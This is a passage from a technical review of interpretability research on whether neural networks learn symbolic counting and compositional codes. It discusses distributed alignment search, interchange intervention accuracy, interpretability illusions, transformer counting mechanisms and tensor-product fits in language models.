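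They respond that a contrived map can show that a network implements a program, but that not every implementation explains what the network does. They describe a circuit that determines whether two pairs of objects match in the same way. It compares the first pair and separately calculates the final answer from all four objects. It never compares the second pair by itself, although an experimenter can work out that comparison from the other two results. To change the first comparison without affecting the second, the experimenter has to fix one variable and also replace the rule that calculates the final answer. Many people would hesitate to say that this circuit compares each pair and then compares the results.

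Geiger and colleagues think this hesitation arises because people want explanations that let them predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. A program helps only if the network encodes it in a form that the network itself can use. Linear maps have an advantage because units compute weighted sums and can easily read a linear code. But Geiger and colleagues don't think linear maps will be right for every system, and Csordás and colleagues' onion code is a case where they are not.

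### Controls for the counting networks

The theorem does not apply to the counting results because Grant and colleagues used only orthogonal and linear maps. Their orthogonal maps also failed in many cases, whereas an unrestricted map should have fitted every case.

The training curves provide a partial control. Early in training, when the Multi-Object GRUs couldn't yet do the task, the IIA for Count with orthogonal maps was close to zero. So an orthogonal map can't make an untrained GRU count the way flexible maps made random Pythia models solve their task. Sutter and colleagues found a similar pattern in the largest Pythia model, where the IIA of orthogonal maps roughly followed the model's own performance but was sometimes higher.

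This control is only partial because the counting test is so strict. A random language model needs to produce only one of two names, while a GRU has to produce a series of R's and then EOS. An untrained GRU may have no hidden state that leads to such a sequence, in which case every map would fail. A better control would be a network that can produce the right sequences but doesn't need to count the D's. For example, researchers could train a GRU with 20 different triggers, each specifying a number of responses. It would learn to count down, but it could ignore the D's. If a search still found a Count variable in its demonstration phase, the method would be finding variables that the network doesn't use.

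Grant and colleagues report no test of linear maps on untrained networks in their main text, and their Increment-Up control used trained networks. An untrained control matters because linear maps have more freedom than orthogonal ones. When the block contains 64 of a GRU's 128 dimensions, an orthogonal swap has 4,096 free parameters and a general linear swap has 8,192. Even an untrained GRU's state depends on the tokens it has received, so a linear map might find a usable count in it.

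Another control, developed for probes, would be easy to adapt. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed also training a probe on a task with arbitrary labels to measure how much it can memorise, and Arora and colleagues applied the idea to causal methods in 2024. For a counting network, the arbitrary task could be a program whose counts are in a scrambled order, such as 1, 14, 6 and 11. If linear maps fitted this program nearly as well as the Up-Down program, their high scores would be weak evidence that the network runs the Up-Down program. Another test would be to learn the map from counts up to 10 and then try it on counts from 11 to 20. The map should keep working if it has found a direction along which the count moves in equal steps, but fail if it is a lookup table.

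### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

Orthogonal maps have a different weakness. A swap can change a network's behaviour by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an "interpretability illusion".

A three-unit network can illustrate this. Suppose units 1 and 3 both equal the count, unit 2 is always 0, and the number of responses left is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. Unit 1 has no effect on that number, so unit 3 alone normally determines it. The table shows what happens when an experimenter swaps different parts of the state.

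| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Responses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| After swap of unit 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| After orthogonal swap along (1, 1, 0) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
| After swap of units 1 and 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The swap along $(1, 1, 0)$ gives exactly the right answer without changing unit 3. It takes half of the difference in unit 1, which has no effect on the output, and moves it into unit 2, which affects the output but is dormant in ordinary runs. The last row is a warning sign because swapping both units completely has no effect.

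Exact cancellation between units can have a similar effect even if none of them is dormant. Grant and colleagues, in their later study of causal interventions, give the example of a decision that depends on the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

in a network where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal. The decision normally depends only on the last two units. If the target is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and the source is $(3, 3, -1, -1)$, copying $h_2$ alone gives $(1, 3, 1, 1)$ and changes $y$ from 1 to −1. The decision now matches the source, although $h_3$ and $h_4$ haven't changed. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

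Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov in 2024 that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the swaps, and that whether something is an illusion depends on the definition of a cause. The definition matters for the three-unit network because an experimenter can use the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ to control the number of responses, but the direction is misleading as an account of how the network counts when nobody intervenes. A claim about an emergent variable is supposed to describe how the network counts without intervention.

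The counting task makes this kind of illusion harder to produce, because a swapped state has to persist through many further updates. Suppose that each R in the three-unit network lowers unit 3 by 1 and resets unit 2 to 0. After the swap along $(1, 1, 0)$, the network would produce two responses instead of five and fail the test. It would pass only if unit 2 kept its unnatural value of 1.5 until the end. A high IIA over long sequences is therefore better evidence than the same score on a single output, but it is not conclusive, because the search for the map optimises performance on these same sequences and could favour a dormant pathway that persists.

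### States the network never visits

In the three-unit example, the swapped state is one that the network would never reach by itself. Grant and colleagues proved that this happens very easily. Suppose that all the natural states for one answer lie in a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Take a source at $c + (r, 0)$ and a target at $c + (0, r)$, both on the edge of the disc. Copying the first coordinate from the source into the target gives

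$$h^v = c + (r, r), \qquad \lVert h^v - c \rVert = \sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

which is outside the disc. The same problem arises for almost any shape. If the natural states form a convex set, every swap stays inside only when the set is a box with sides parallel to the coordinates being swapped. In other words, every value of one coordinate has to occur with every value of the others.

They also found such divergence in large language models, using three common methods, one of them a version of DAS. They measured it with the Earth Mover's Distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, the altered states were further from the natural states than two samples of natural states were from each other.

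Nearly every count occurs in both phases, so swapping Count or Phase rarely creates an unnatural combination. The Up-Up program's variables are more constrained, because Resp Count never exceeds Demo Count. Copying a Demo Count of 3 into a run with five responses creates a state that no correct run contains. With the sampling that Grant and colleagues describe, this would happen in about 17 per cent of Demo Count swaps unless they excluded such cases. A network that did run the Up-Up program could fail all of these swaps and still score about 0.83, so such failures can't explain why the Multi-Object networks scored only about 0.5.

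Not all divergence is harmful. If $W$ is the matrix of weights that reads a hidden state, and the swap adds an unnatural component $v$ for which $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and the later computation is unaffected. Divergence can also be harmless when a variable matters only through its sign. The small LSTM's Phase variable may be an example. It is about −1 in the demonstration and positive in the response, but its exact positive value depends slightly on the count. Swapping it between runs with different counts would create unnatural combinations, but these would do no harm if the network only uses the sign.

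Grant and colleagues call divergence "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways or leaves behind changes that appear only in other contexts. They describe an artificial network in which an intervention turns on a normally inactive unit and can cause both problems. After the intervention, a context signal changes the network's answer once it exceeds 0.75, instead of the usual 1.25. An experimenter who tested only weak signals would conclude that the intervention had worked perfectly. The same divergence can be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling which.

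They do have a method for reducing divergence. For each swap, they find natural states that already have the values the swapped state is supposed to have, and average them to get a counterfactual latent vector $h_{CL}$. They then add a penalty to the usual DAS loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{DAS} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h^v - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h^v, h_{CL})\right)$$

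The penalty is small when the swapped state is close to this average and points in the same direction. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced divergence without lowering the IIA.

In a simpler artificial task with ten classes, they applied a modified penalty only to the dimensions that carried the variables. Used without the ordinary DAS loss, the penalty reduced divergence along those dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, with an IIA of 0.9988 compared with 0.997. Such similar IIAs do not reveal that one map created much less natural states. The penalty also improved results when they learned a map on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 maps, divergence in training accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in IIA on the other group. However, the maps came from three training methods, so some of this relationship may reflect other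 differences between the methods.

This penalty would be easy to apply to the counting networks, because there are plenty of natural states to average for each count and phase. If the IIA for Count stayed above 0.9 while the swapped states remained close to natural ones, hidden pathways would be a much less likely explanation.

### What IIA misses

IIA also misses some kinds of failure because it checks only the network's output. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than 30 ways of scoring explanations on systems whose correct explanations they already knew, including simulated gases, logic circuits and a computer processor. They also designed six pairs of explanations, each with one valid explanation and one subtly invalid one. IIA detected the invalid one in only two pairs.

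Their own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, detected all six. It is the average difference between the program and the network after matching interventions:

$$\text{CAE} = \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(P(\nu),\ \tau(N(\mu))\big)\big]$$

Here $\nu$ is an intervention on the program $P$, $\mu$ is a matching intervention on the network $N$, $\tau$ translates the network's activity into the program's values, and $D$ measures the difference. The measure also includes random changes to the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out, which should make no difference if those parts are irrelevant. Without this check, the measure did not detect two of the six failures.

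Researchers could run the same check on a counting network by keeping the Count and Phase blocks, replacing the rest of the hidden state with values from random runs, and seeing whether the number of responses stays the same. An ordinary Count swap doesn't test this, because it leaves the rest of the target's state in place. The check would be especially useful for the Same-Object LSTMs, which seem to store more than the Up-Down program needs.

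Méloux and colleagues also found that detecting an error that affects a fraction $p$ of inputs takes a number of interventions proportional to $1/p$. Swaps with a source count of 20 are so rare in Grant and colleagues' tests that the overall IIA would hardly change if the network mishandled all of them. The new measure can only test a map that someone has already supplied, and a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

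### When several programs fit

An alignment may also fail to identify a single program. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit one network, and that one algorithm can fit several different parts of it. In the counting networks, for example, linear maps fit both the Up-Down and the Up-Up program.

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) studied explanations in which each variable has its own block of dimensions. They found that a change of coordinates preserves every such explanation only if it rearranges values within blocks and then, at most, moves the coordinates to new positions. The dimensions inside a block of 16 or 64 therefore have no fixed meaning, and two searches can find very different coordinates for the same variable.

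Changing from the Up-Up variables to the Up-Down count mixes blocks:

$$(\text{demo},\ \text{resp}) \mapsto (\text{demo} - \text{resp},\ \text{resp})$$

In the old coordinates, an experimenter can set Demo Count to 5 regardless of the other variable's value. In the new coordinates, the same intervention sets Count to 5 minus Resp Count, so its effect depends on the current state. The two programs therefore differ in more than their variable names, and high linear scores for both don't establish which one the network runs.

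It may be possible to compare networks without deciding which program they run. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of two networks by altering parts that don't affect their behaviour. If the networks use the same algorithm, the internal activity of one should be about as similar to that of the other's variants as to that of its own. They tested this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 variants of each. Similarity scores were high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different algorithms based on sorting, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

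For the numeric equivalence task, researchers could build one network by hand to run the Up-Down program and another to run the Up-Up program, then compare a trained GRU with both. Sun and Toneva measure similarity by how well a linear transformation can turn each network's activity into the other's. Count can be calculated from the Up-Up program's two variables but not the other way round, so their method should be able to distinguish the two hand-built networks. A trained GRU with a faint trace of the original quantity would be harder to classify, because the trace could make it resemble the Up-Up network even if the GRU never uses it.

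## Do transformers keep a running count?

Transformers can also learn the numeric equivalence task, but unlike the recurrent networks, the small ones that Grant and colleagues trained don't carry a count from token to token. Instead, they recompute whether to stop from the earlier tokens at every step. Large language models represent counts internally, and they can also keep a running record in the text they write.

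### Attention

A transformer has a separate vector for every token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Within each layer, a step called attention lets each token's vector take in information from earlier tokens. The layer first computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. To update the token at position $t$, it compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens up to and including $t$, then takes a weighted average of their values:

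$$s_i = e^{\,q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{output}_t = \frac{\sum_{i \le t} s_i\, v_i}{\sum_{i \le t} s_i}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors, and $s_i$ increases with how well token $i$'s key matches the query. Softmax divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1. The layer adds the result to the token's vector and then passes each vector separately through a small feedforward network.

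A transformer has access to every earlier token, so it can process the whole demonstration again each time it makes a prediction. Attention by itself doesn't take the order of tokens into account, so most transformers add information about position. Grant and colleagues used two kinds of two-layer transformer. "NoPE" transformers have no positional encoding, while in "RoPE" transformers the match between a query and a key also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

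### A program that recounts at every step

Grant and colleagues compared these transformers with a program that has no stored count. It gives every token an Input Value, which is +1 for a demonstration token, −1 for a response token and 0 for anything else. At each step it adds up all the Input Values so far, and it ends the sequence if the trigger has arrived and the total is 0. After `BOS D D D T R R` the total is

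$$0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 - 1 - 1 = 1$$

When the next R arrives, the program adds up all eight numbers from the beginning instead of subtracting 1 from this total. Grant and colleagues call such solutions anti-Markovian, because no single state holds everything from the past that the program needs to continue.

This program produces the same outputs as the Up-Down program but responds differently to interventions. Unlike overwriting Count, overwriting the total has no lasting effect, because the next step recalculates it from the tokens. Changing one token's Input Value has a lasting effect, because every later total includes it.

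### Swapping states in two-layer transformers

Grant and colleagues began by replacing the whole hidden state that the first layer produced for a response token with the corresponding state from another run. After this swap, a GRU would continue from where the other run had stopped. The RoPE transformers instead continued the original sequence in 96.4 per cent of trials, and in 94.9 per cent when the training sequences included filler ("void") tokens.

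A two-layer transformer could carry a count from one token to later ones only in the output of its first layer. Before the first attention step, a token's vector contains no information from other tokens, and after the second, no later token can read it.

They then used distributed alignment search (DAS) with orthogonal maps to look for Count in these states and for Input Value in the token vectors that enter the first layer. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

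| Variable | RoPE, Multi-Object | RoPE, with filler tokens | NoPE, Multi-Object | NoPE, with filler tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input Value | 0.800 | 0.935 | 0.882 | 0.982 |
| Count | 0.127 | 0.124 | 0.111 | 0.110 |

(Grant and colleagues' own table labels the filler columns "Same-Object", but their text gives 0.935 as the score with filler tokens. The NoPE transformers also never reached the required 99 per cent accuracy on the Same-Object task.)

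The scores for Count are barely above the roughly 0.08 expected from a network unaffected by the swaps. Suppose the target run has received `BOS D2 D2 D3 T R R`, so one response remains. If an Input Value swap gives the last R the Input Value of a D from another run, the total rises from 1 to 3, and the network should produce three more responses.

About half of these swaps involve two tokens of the same kind and should change nothing, so a network unaffected by any swap would score about 0.5. A score of 0.800 therefore means at least 60 per cent of the other swaps worked, and 0.935 means at least 87 per cent did. Even the higher score is less impressive than a high score for Count in a GRU, because the vectors entering the first layer contain little besides the token's identity. Giving an R the Input Value of a D is therefore close to replacing the R with a D.

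Grant and colleagues say the RoPE transformers scored lower, at 0.800, because they partly rely on position. In an ordinary Multi-Object sequence, EOS is always twice as far from BOS as the trigger is, so a network that can locate the trigger doesn't need to count. The attention weights fit this explanation, since the network attended surprisingly little to the R's. Filler tokens break the link between position and quantity, but with them the score also rose in the NoPE transformers, which receive no positional encoding. Haviv and colleagues found in 2022 that such transformers can infer position in other ways, so these may have done the same, or the filler tokens may have changed what the networks learned for another reason.

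### How one layer can find the stopping point

To show how attention could do this, Grant and colleagues analysed a one-layer NoPE transformer on a simplified task with no BOS or trigger, in which a sequence of quantity two is `D D R R E`. Without positional information, every D has the same value $v_D$ and gets the same strength $s_D$ from a response token's query. The same is true of the R's. After $n$ D's and $m$ R's, the output of attention is

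$$\frac{n\,s_D v_D + m\,s_R v_R}{n\,s_D + m\,s_R}$$

In the simplest case, the two strengths are equal and there is a direction along which $v_D$ is +1 and $v_R$ is −1. The output along that direction is then

$$\frac{n - m}{n + m}$$

which is 0 exactly when the responses match the demonstration. The denominator changes the size of the output but never the point at which it reaches 0.

Such a network could stop at the right place without a consistent code for the number of responses left. With one response left, the output would be 1/5 after three D's and two R's, but only 1/39 after 20 D's and 19 R's. Because the code for the same count would vary with context, it would fail the first test for a symbol.

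Grant and colleagues tested the mechanism by adding one extra R's contribution to both sums:

$$\frac{s_R v_R + \sum_i s_i v_i}{s_R + \sum_i s_i}$$

In the simple case, after three D's and one R, this changes the output from 0.5 to 0.2, its normal value after the second R, so the network should stop one response early. Adding a D's contribution should make it stop one response late. In a simulation with a trained one-layer transformer, these additions moved the stopping point as predicted every time.

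This success rate is not very informative, because a network that can do the task would almost certainly succeed here too. The layer's output depends only on how many D's and R's it has received, so adding an R's contribution gives exactly the output for a sequence with one more R. The experiment illustrates that a one-layer transformer can treat the sequence as an unordered collection of tokens, but it can't confirm the particular values +1 and −1.

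### Does a running count need one layer per token?

Grant and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why their transformers don't carry a count. Let $s_i$ be a state that the network updates with each token:

$$s_i = g(s_{i-1}, x_i)$$

A transformer layer updates all tokens at once, and each token can read only what the previous layer produced. If the first token's state is ready after layer 1, the second token can't use it until layer 2, the third can't use that result until layer 3, and so on. A state that depends on $t$ successive updates therefore needs at least $t$ layers. With a quantity of 20, there are 41 tokens between BOS and EOS, so a two-layer transformer has far too few layers.

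The argument is sound for a state that can be built only from the one before it. However, the theorem assumes that position $i$ holds $s_i$ if and only if the network has at least $i$ layers, and the "only if" already contains the conclusion. The proof adds that information can't cross more than one new position per layer. That isn't true of attention in general, which can read from every earlier position in a single step.

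A count doesn't have to be built from the previous count, because it is a sum:

$$s_t = \sum_{i \le t} a(x_i)$$

where $a$ is +1, −1 or 0. Suppose that attention gives all $N$ tokens equal weight. One coordinate of the output can then hold the average Input Value, $(n-m)/N$. If BOS has a value of 1 in a second coordinate and every other token has 0 there, that coordinate holds $1/N$. Dividing the first by the second gives $n - m$, and a feedforward network can approximate this division over the short sequences in this task. One layer is therefore enough to encode the count at every position. The theorem rules out updating a count token by token in a shallow transformer, but it doesn't rule out having one.

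The swaps for Count would not detect a count of this kind, because the model recalculates the count at the next token without using the altered one. Researchers could test for it by swapping the count at one position and scoring only the prediction made there.

Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, also describe the need for one layer per handoff as a limit on one way of counting, not on transformers. They studied a single attention layer that counts the spaces in a sequence of spaces and letters that ends with a marker symbol. The layer can count exactly at any length if attention adds up the weighted values without dividing by the total weight.

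With ordinary softmax, a linear readout can't be exact, but it can be right after rounding. In one construction, the end symbol gets $\gamma$ times the weight of any other token, and the readout multiplies the result by $\gamma$. For $n$ spaces and no letters, the answer is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\gamma\, n}{n + \gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 100$, a sequence of 40 spaces gives 28.6. With $\gamma = 3{,}200$, it gives 39.51, which rounds to 40. Longer sequences require larger parameters, which training doesn't easily find. Shaffy and colleagues trained six such networks on sequences of up to 250 symbols. On average, the networks got about 99 per cent of unseen inputs right, but only one could count every possible input correctly.

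### Shortcuts and their price

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved a much more general result. Any process with a fixed number of states has what they call a shortcut, a transformer that reproduces $T$ steps of the process with far fewer than $T$ layers. Their basic construction combines the effects of tokens instead of passing along a state. One round combines the effects of neighbouring tokens in pairs, the next combines the pairs, and so on, so 41 tokens take six rounds. Some processes need only one layer. For example, a transformer can find whether a string has an odd number of 1s by using attention to add up the 1s and the feedforward network to convert the total to "odd" or "even".

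Transformers can also learn shortcuts through training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to follow 19 different automata over 100 steps, and for every automaton the best run was more than 99 per cent accurate. But when the task was to tell whether the number of 1s was odd or even, the transformers did worse if that number was unusual for the training data, and their accuracy dropped sharply on longer strings. An LSTM remained perfect in both cases. This is probably because the transformer's feedforward network has to learn separately whether each total is odd, which is more like Marcus's table of names than a rule, whereas a recurrent network only has to switch between two states.

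Counting is also an unusually easy case because additions can happen in any order. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained four-layer transformers to track a series of operations. When the operations were like turns of an eight-position dial, which can be added in any order, the transformer gave the exact position 99.26 per cent of the time. When they were rearrangements of four objects, where order matters, another transformer narrowed the 12 possible results to the right group of four 99.96 per cent of the time, but chose the right member of the group only about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing within the group. Some of their LSTMs and GRUs learned to track rearrangements of five objects exactly.

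The Multi-Object task resembles the dial, since each token contributes the same amount wherever it appears. In the Same-Object task, a C counts as +1 before the trigger and −1 after it, so order matters. This may be why none of the NoPE transformers reached 99 per cent on this task. Two layers should still be enough in principle, since the first could mark which C's follow the trigger and the second could add them up.

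### Counts inside a large language model

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines a large transformer that does have an explicit count. It describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic language model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens of varying length, so it has to estimate how many characters the current line already contains.

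Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150. The averages followed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variance. A straight line would have been less practical, because fitting 150 points on it would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between points. A curve through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about the same length.

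The model also uses this count. In one prompt where the current line was 42 characters long, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activity for 42 with the average for other counts, and this changed whether the model started a new line. Changing the activity only in the six dimensions was enough.

Even so, the model doesn't seem to add each token's length to a stored total. Instead, several attention heads estimate the count in parallel at every token. Each head attends mostly to the last line break if it is recent, and otherwise spreads its attention over the latest tokens. The head's estimate is based on about four characters per token, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Different heads are sensitive over different ranges, and their sum is more precise than any of them alone. Five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads across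 the first two layers reached 0.97.

Gurnee and colleagues could also disrupt the count by diverting some of these heads' attention from the line break. In records of changes to computer code, the characters `@@` mark a boundary much as a line break does. When the researchers inserted them into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, some heads attended to them as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line correctly. A stored running total wouldn't depend on finding the line break again at each step. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore has a count that causally affects its predictions but that it mostly recalculates. The label "anti-Markovian" can obscure this possibility.

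### Do deeper transformers pass a count along?

A network with dozens of layers can pass some information from one token to the next several times. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) found evidence of this in open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The models had to count a row of identical items. When Dai and Fan replaced the internal states of the last few items with those from another row, the models carried forward the other row's count. In Grant and colleagues' two-layer transformers, replacing a state had almost no effect. The larger models must therefore store at least part of the count near the end of the row, though this doesn't establish that they add 1 at each item.

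As in smaller networks, a transformer doesn't always use a count that researchers can read from its hidden states. Dai and Fan could read the count from the final token at every depth they examined in six models, but changing it along the direction they had found almost never changed the answer. Shifting it across the positions of all the items did change the answer in three of the models. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) describes a model whose hidden states represented the correct count while its output was wrong. When the answer was 7, the token for 7 ranked only 70th among about 152,000 possible tokens.

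Large counts are also less distinct than small ones, as they may be in the GRUs. Shaffy and colleagues found that in the final layer of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, the gaps between neighbouring counts were less than half as wide from 91 to 100 as from 1 to 10.

### Counting in writing

A transformer can get around the limit on handoffs by writing down its intermediate results. Each token it writes becomes a new input, so a result that took every layer to compute is available to the first layer at the next step. Grant and colleagues point out that a written "chain of thought" can carry a cumulative state in this way. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out each state and to favour recent tokens. These networks learned step-by-step solutions that kept working on longer strings, as the LSTM's did.

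Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, had language models count records about cities scattered through texts of different lengths, either answering at once or reasoning in writing first. Without written reasoning, median accuracy on short texts fell from 100 per cent for three records to 30 per cent for ten and zero for 20. Written reasoning raised accuracy, averaged over all the text lengths and record counts tested, by 28 to 63 percentage points in each of the 12 comparisons.

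Qwen3-8B spreads its attention over all the records when it answers at once. When it reasons in writing, it lists the records one by one, and some attention heads focus on the next record before each new item. For texts with ten records, a simple classifier could identify how many the model had reached with 46 per cent accuracy from its internal states at the records themselves, and with 98 per cent accuracy from its states at the written items. Listing can still fail at any step. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of failure, the model would complete a list of 20 only about 82 per cent of the time.

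To test whether these states guide the listing, Shan and colleagues copied the state at one written item into the position of the item before it. The lists had no numbers, so the text didn't show how far the model had got. A model that followed the copied state would skip a record. Qwen did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma, another language model, in 21 of 30, compared with none for Qwen and two for Gemma in the control trials. After skipping a record, the models nearly always continued correctly from the new place.

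This is a running state in the Markovian sense, but it may not be a number. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the copied states contain the record's content as well as the count. A model could therefore find the next record by remembering which city it listed last, without counting.

The final answer depends on the written list. When Shan and colleagues erased each model's internal representations of the original records but kept those of the list, accuracy stayed at 97 per cent for Qwen and 70 per cent for Gemma. When they erased the representations of the list instead, accuracy fell to 1 per cent for Qwen and 15 per cent for Gemma. The models might read a running count from the last item, or they might count the whole list at once, which would be easier than counting records scattered through a long text.

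Shan and colleagues found the same contrast in small transformers they trained from scratch to count certain letters in a passage. A model that first listed the letters it found reached 95 per cent accuracy, while one that answered directly levelled off at 21 per cent.

Writing helps much less when the items are identical. Dai and Fan measured how far 205 language models could count a row of repeated symbols before most of their answers were wrong. The median was 50 items and the maximum 627. In 77 models tested with and without written reasoning, the median change was zero, even though reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan argue that a written note helps only if the model can find the place in the input it refers to, and nothing distinguishes the 40th identical symbol from the 41st. The R's in the numeric equivalence task have the same limitation. The transformer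 can reread the R's it has produced, but they are all the same token, so none of them records how many came before it.

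## Does symbolic structure appear in networks beyond counting?

A count is a single number, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was about structures that combine several symbols. A network could count perfectly and still confuse "John saw Mary" with "Mary saw John". Researchers have recently found codes for such structures inside several kinds of ordinary network, including large language models. It is unclear whether this answers the challenge, because some networks still fail on very simple recombinations.

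### Fitting a tensor product to a network

Smolensky proposed tensor products as a way for designers to build structure into a network. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues later asked whether ordinary networks develop the same kind of code through training. They called their method DISCOVER, short for "Dissecting Compositionality in Vector Representations". In one test case, a GRU reads a list of letters such as Q M Z and compresses it into one vector of 64 numbers. A second GRU, the decoder, uses this vector to write the list backwards.

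The researchers first choose a role scheme, which is a guess about how the network identifies positions. The table shows five schemes for the list Q M Z.

| Role scheme | Role of Q | Role of M | Role of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third |
| Right-to-left | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional | 0 before, 2 after | 1 before, 1 after | 2 before, 0 after |
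| Neighbours | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and end |
| No structure | present | present | present |

They then fit a code of the form

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The fitting procedure adjusts the letter vectors $f$, the role vectors $r$, the matrix $W$ and the shift $b$ until $E$ is as close as possible to the vector the GRU produces. $W$ is included because a network might use a tensor product in stretched or rotated coordinates. The researchers then give the decoder $E$ in place of the GRU's vector and score the fit by the share of new lists for which the decoder still writes the whole output correctly.

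With bidirectional roles, the score was at least 99.98 per cent in each of ten reversing GRUs. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well and left-to-right roles did badly, which makes sense for a network that has to write the last letter first. The scheme with no structure did very badly because it represents Q M Z and Z M Q identically.

McCoy and colleagues repeated this with four network designs and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. With bidirectional roles, the lowest average score across the 12 combinations was 0.973, for a transformer whose decoder could see only one vector. The neighbours scheme, which Rumelhart and McClelland used for verbs, did worse every time even though it has 729 roles here and the bidirectional scheme has 21, so a good fit doesn't come simply from having more roles to adjust.

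However, the formula covers many kinds of codes. Csordás and colleagues' smallest GRUs marked a token's position by scaling its vector. If each role vector is a single number, such as 1, 0.4 or 0.16, then $f \otimes r$ is a scaled copy of $f$, so this "onion" code is also a tensor product. DISCOVER can't distinguish it from a code with a separate subspace for each position. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that most known schemes for combining symbols in vectors are special cases of their formula, and that a good fit doesn't show which one a network uses.

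The researcher also has to supply the roles. Bidirectional roles contain all the information in left-to-right roles, so they can fit a network that uses only left-to-right roles. A high score therefore shows that the chosen roles are sufficient, but not that the network makes all the same distinctions. The method also doesn't explain how a network computes its vectors, and the GRUs have no operation for taking a tensor product.

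### Sentences in language models

A transformer has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector for the full stop, which comes after all the words. For each of seven language models, including Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS, they trained another network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector, then tested whether it could do the same from a tensor product fitted to it. When the tensor product used roles for subject, verb and object, the network correctly reconstructed every tested sentence of the kind "The spy helped the poet".

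For more complicated sentences, the reconstructing network got 71 per cent completely right from vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS. It got 96 per cent right from the fitted imitations of those vectors, although it had trained only on the originals. McCoy and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fitted version removing the originals' deviations from a tensor product. The roles that worked best for these sentences were positions in the word order, not grammatical roles.

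Like a probe, this experiment can't show whether the language model uses the code, so the researchers also replaced GPT-OSS's own vectors while it ran. They used six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences. At every layer, they replaced the vectors for every token that varied between problems. GPT-OSS answered almost as accurately as before. The largest difference was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

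The roles for this experiment were much more elaborate. Each token's vector had to hold that token and all the earlier ones, and each role combined the positions of two tokens, such as "subject noun, as stored at the verb". The programming task alone had 3,771 roles. With so many roles, the fit is weaker evidence for any particular structure than the fits to lists of letters.

### Moving a word by changing the vectors

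McCoy and colleagues also replaced single bindings in GPT-OSS's vectors by subtracting one and adding another. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model normally answers −14. Subtracting the code for 3 in its position and adding the code for 8 there should change the answer to −34. Such edits worked 97.8 per cent of the time.

Other edits kept the same words but changed their roles. In one example, the researchers asked GPT-OSS to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. They subtracted the code for *polite* as a modifier of the object and added the code for *polite* as a modifier of the subject, which should make the model write about polite economists. Moving an adjective worked 98 per cent of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit, with 100 trials of each, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent.

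Moving *polite* also moves it earlier in the sentence, so these edits might work even if the network doesn't represent grammatical roles. To check, the researchers made pairs of edits that moved an adjective between the same two places in the word order but between different grammatical positions. They applied each edit to the sentence meant for the other. If only word order mattered, these mismatched edits would still work. In 12 of the 16 mismatched cases, they worked no more than 7 per cent of the time, whereas the matched edits worked at least 94 per cent of the time. In the other four, all involving relative clauses, they worked between 38 and 61 per cent of the time, so word order probably matters there as well.

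### Pairs missing from the fit

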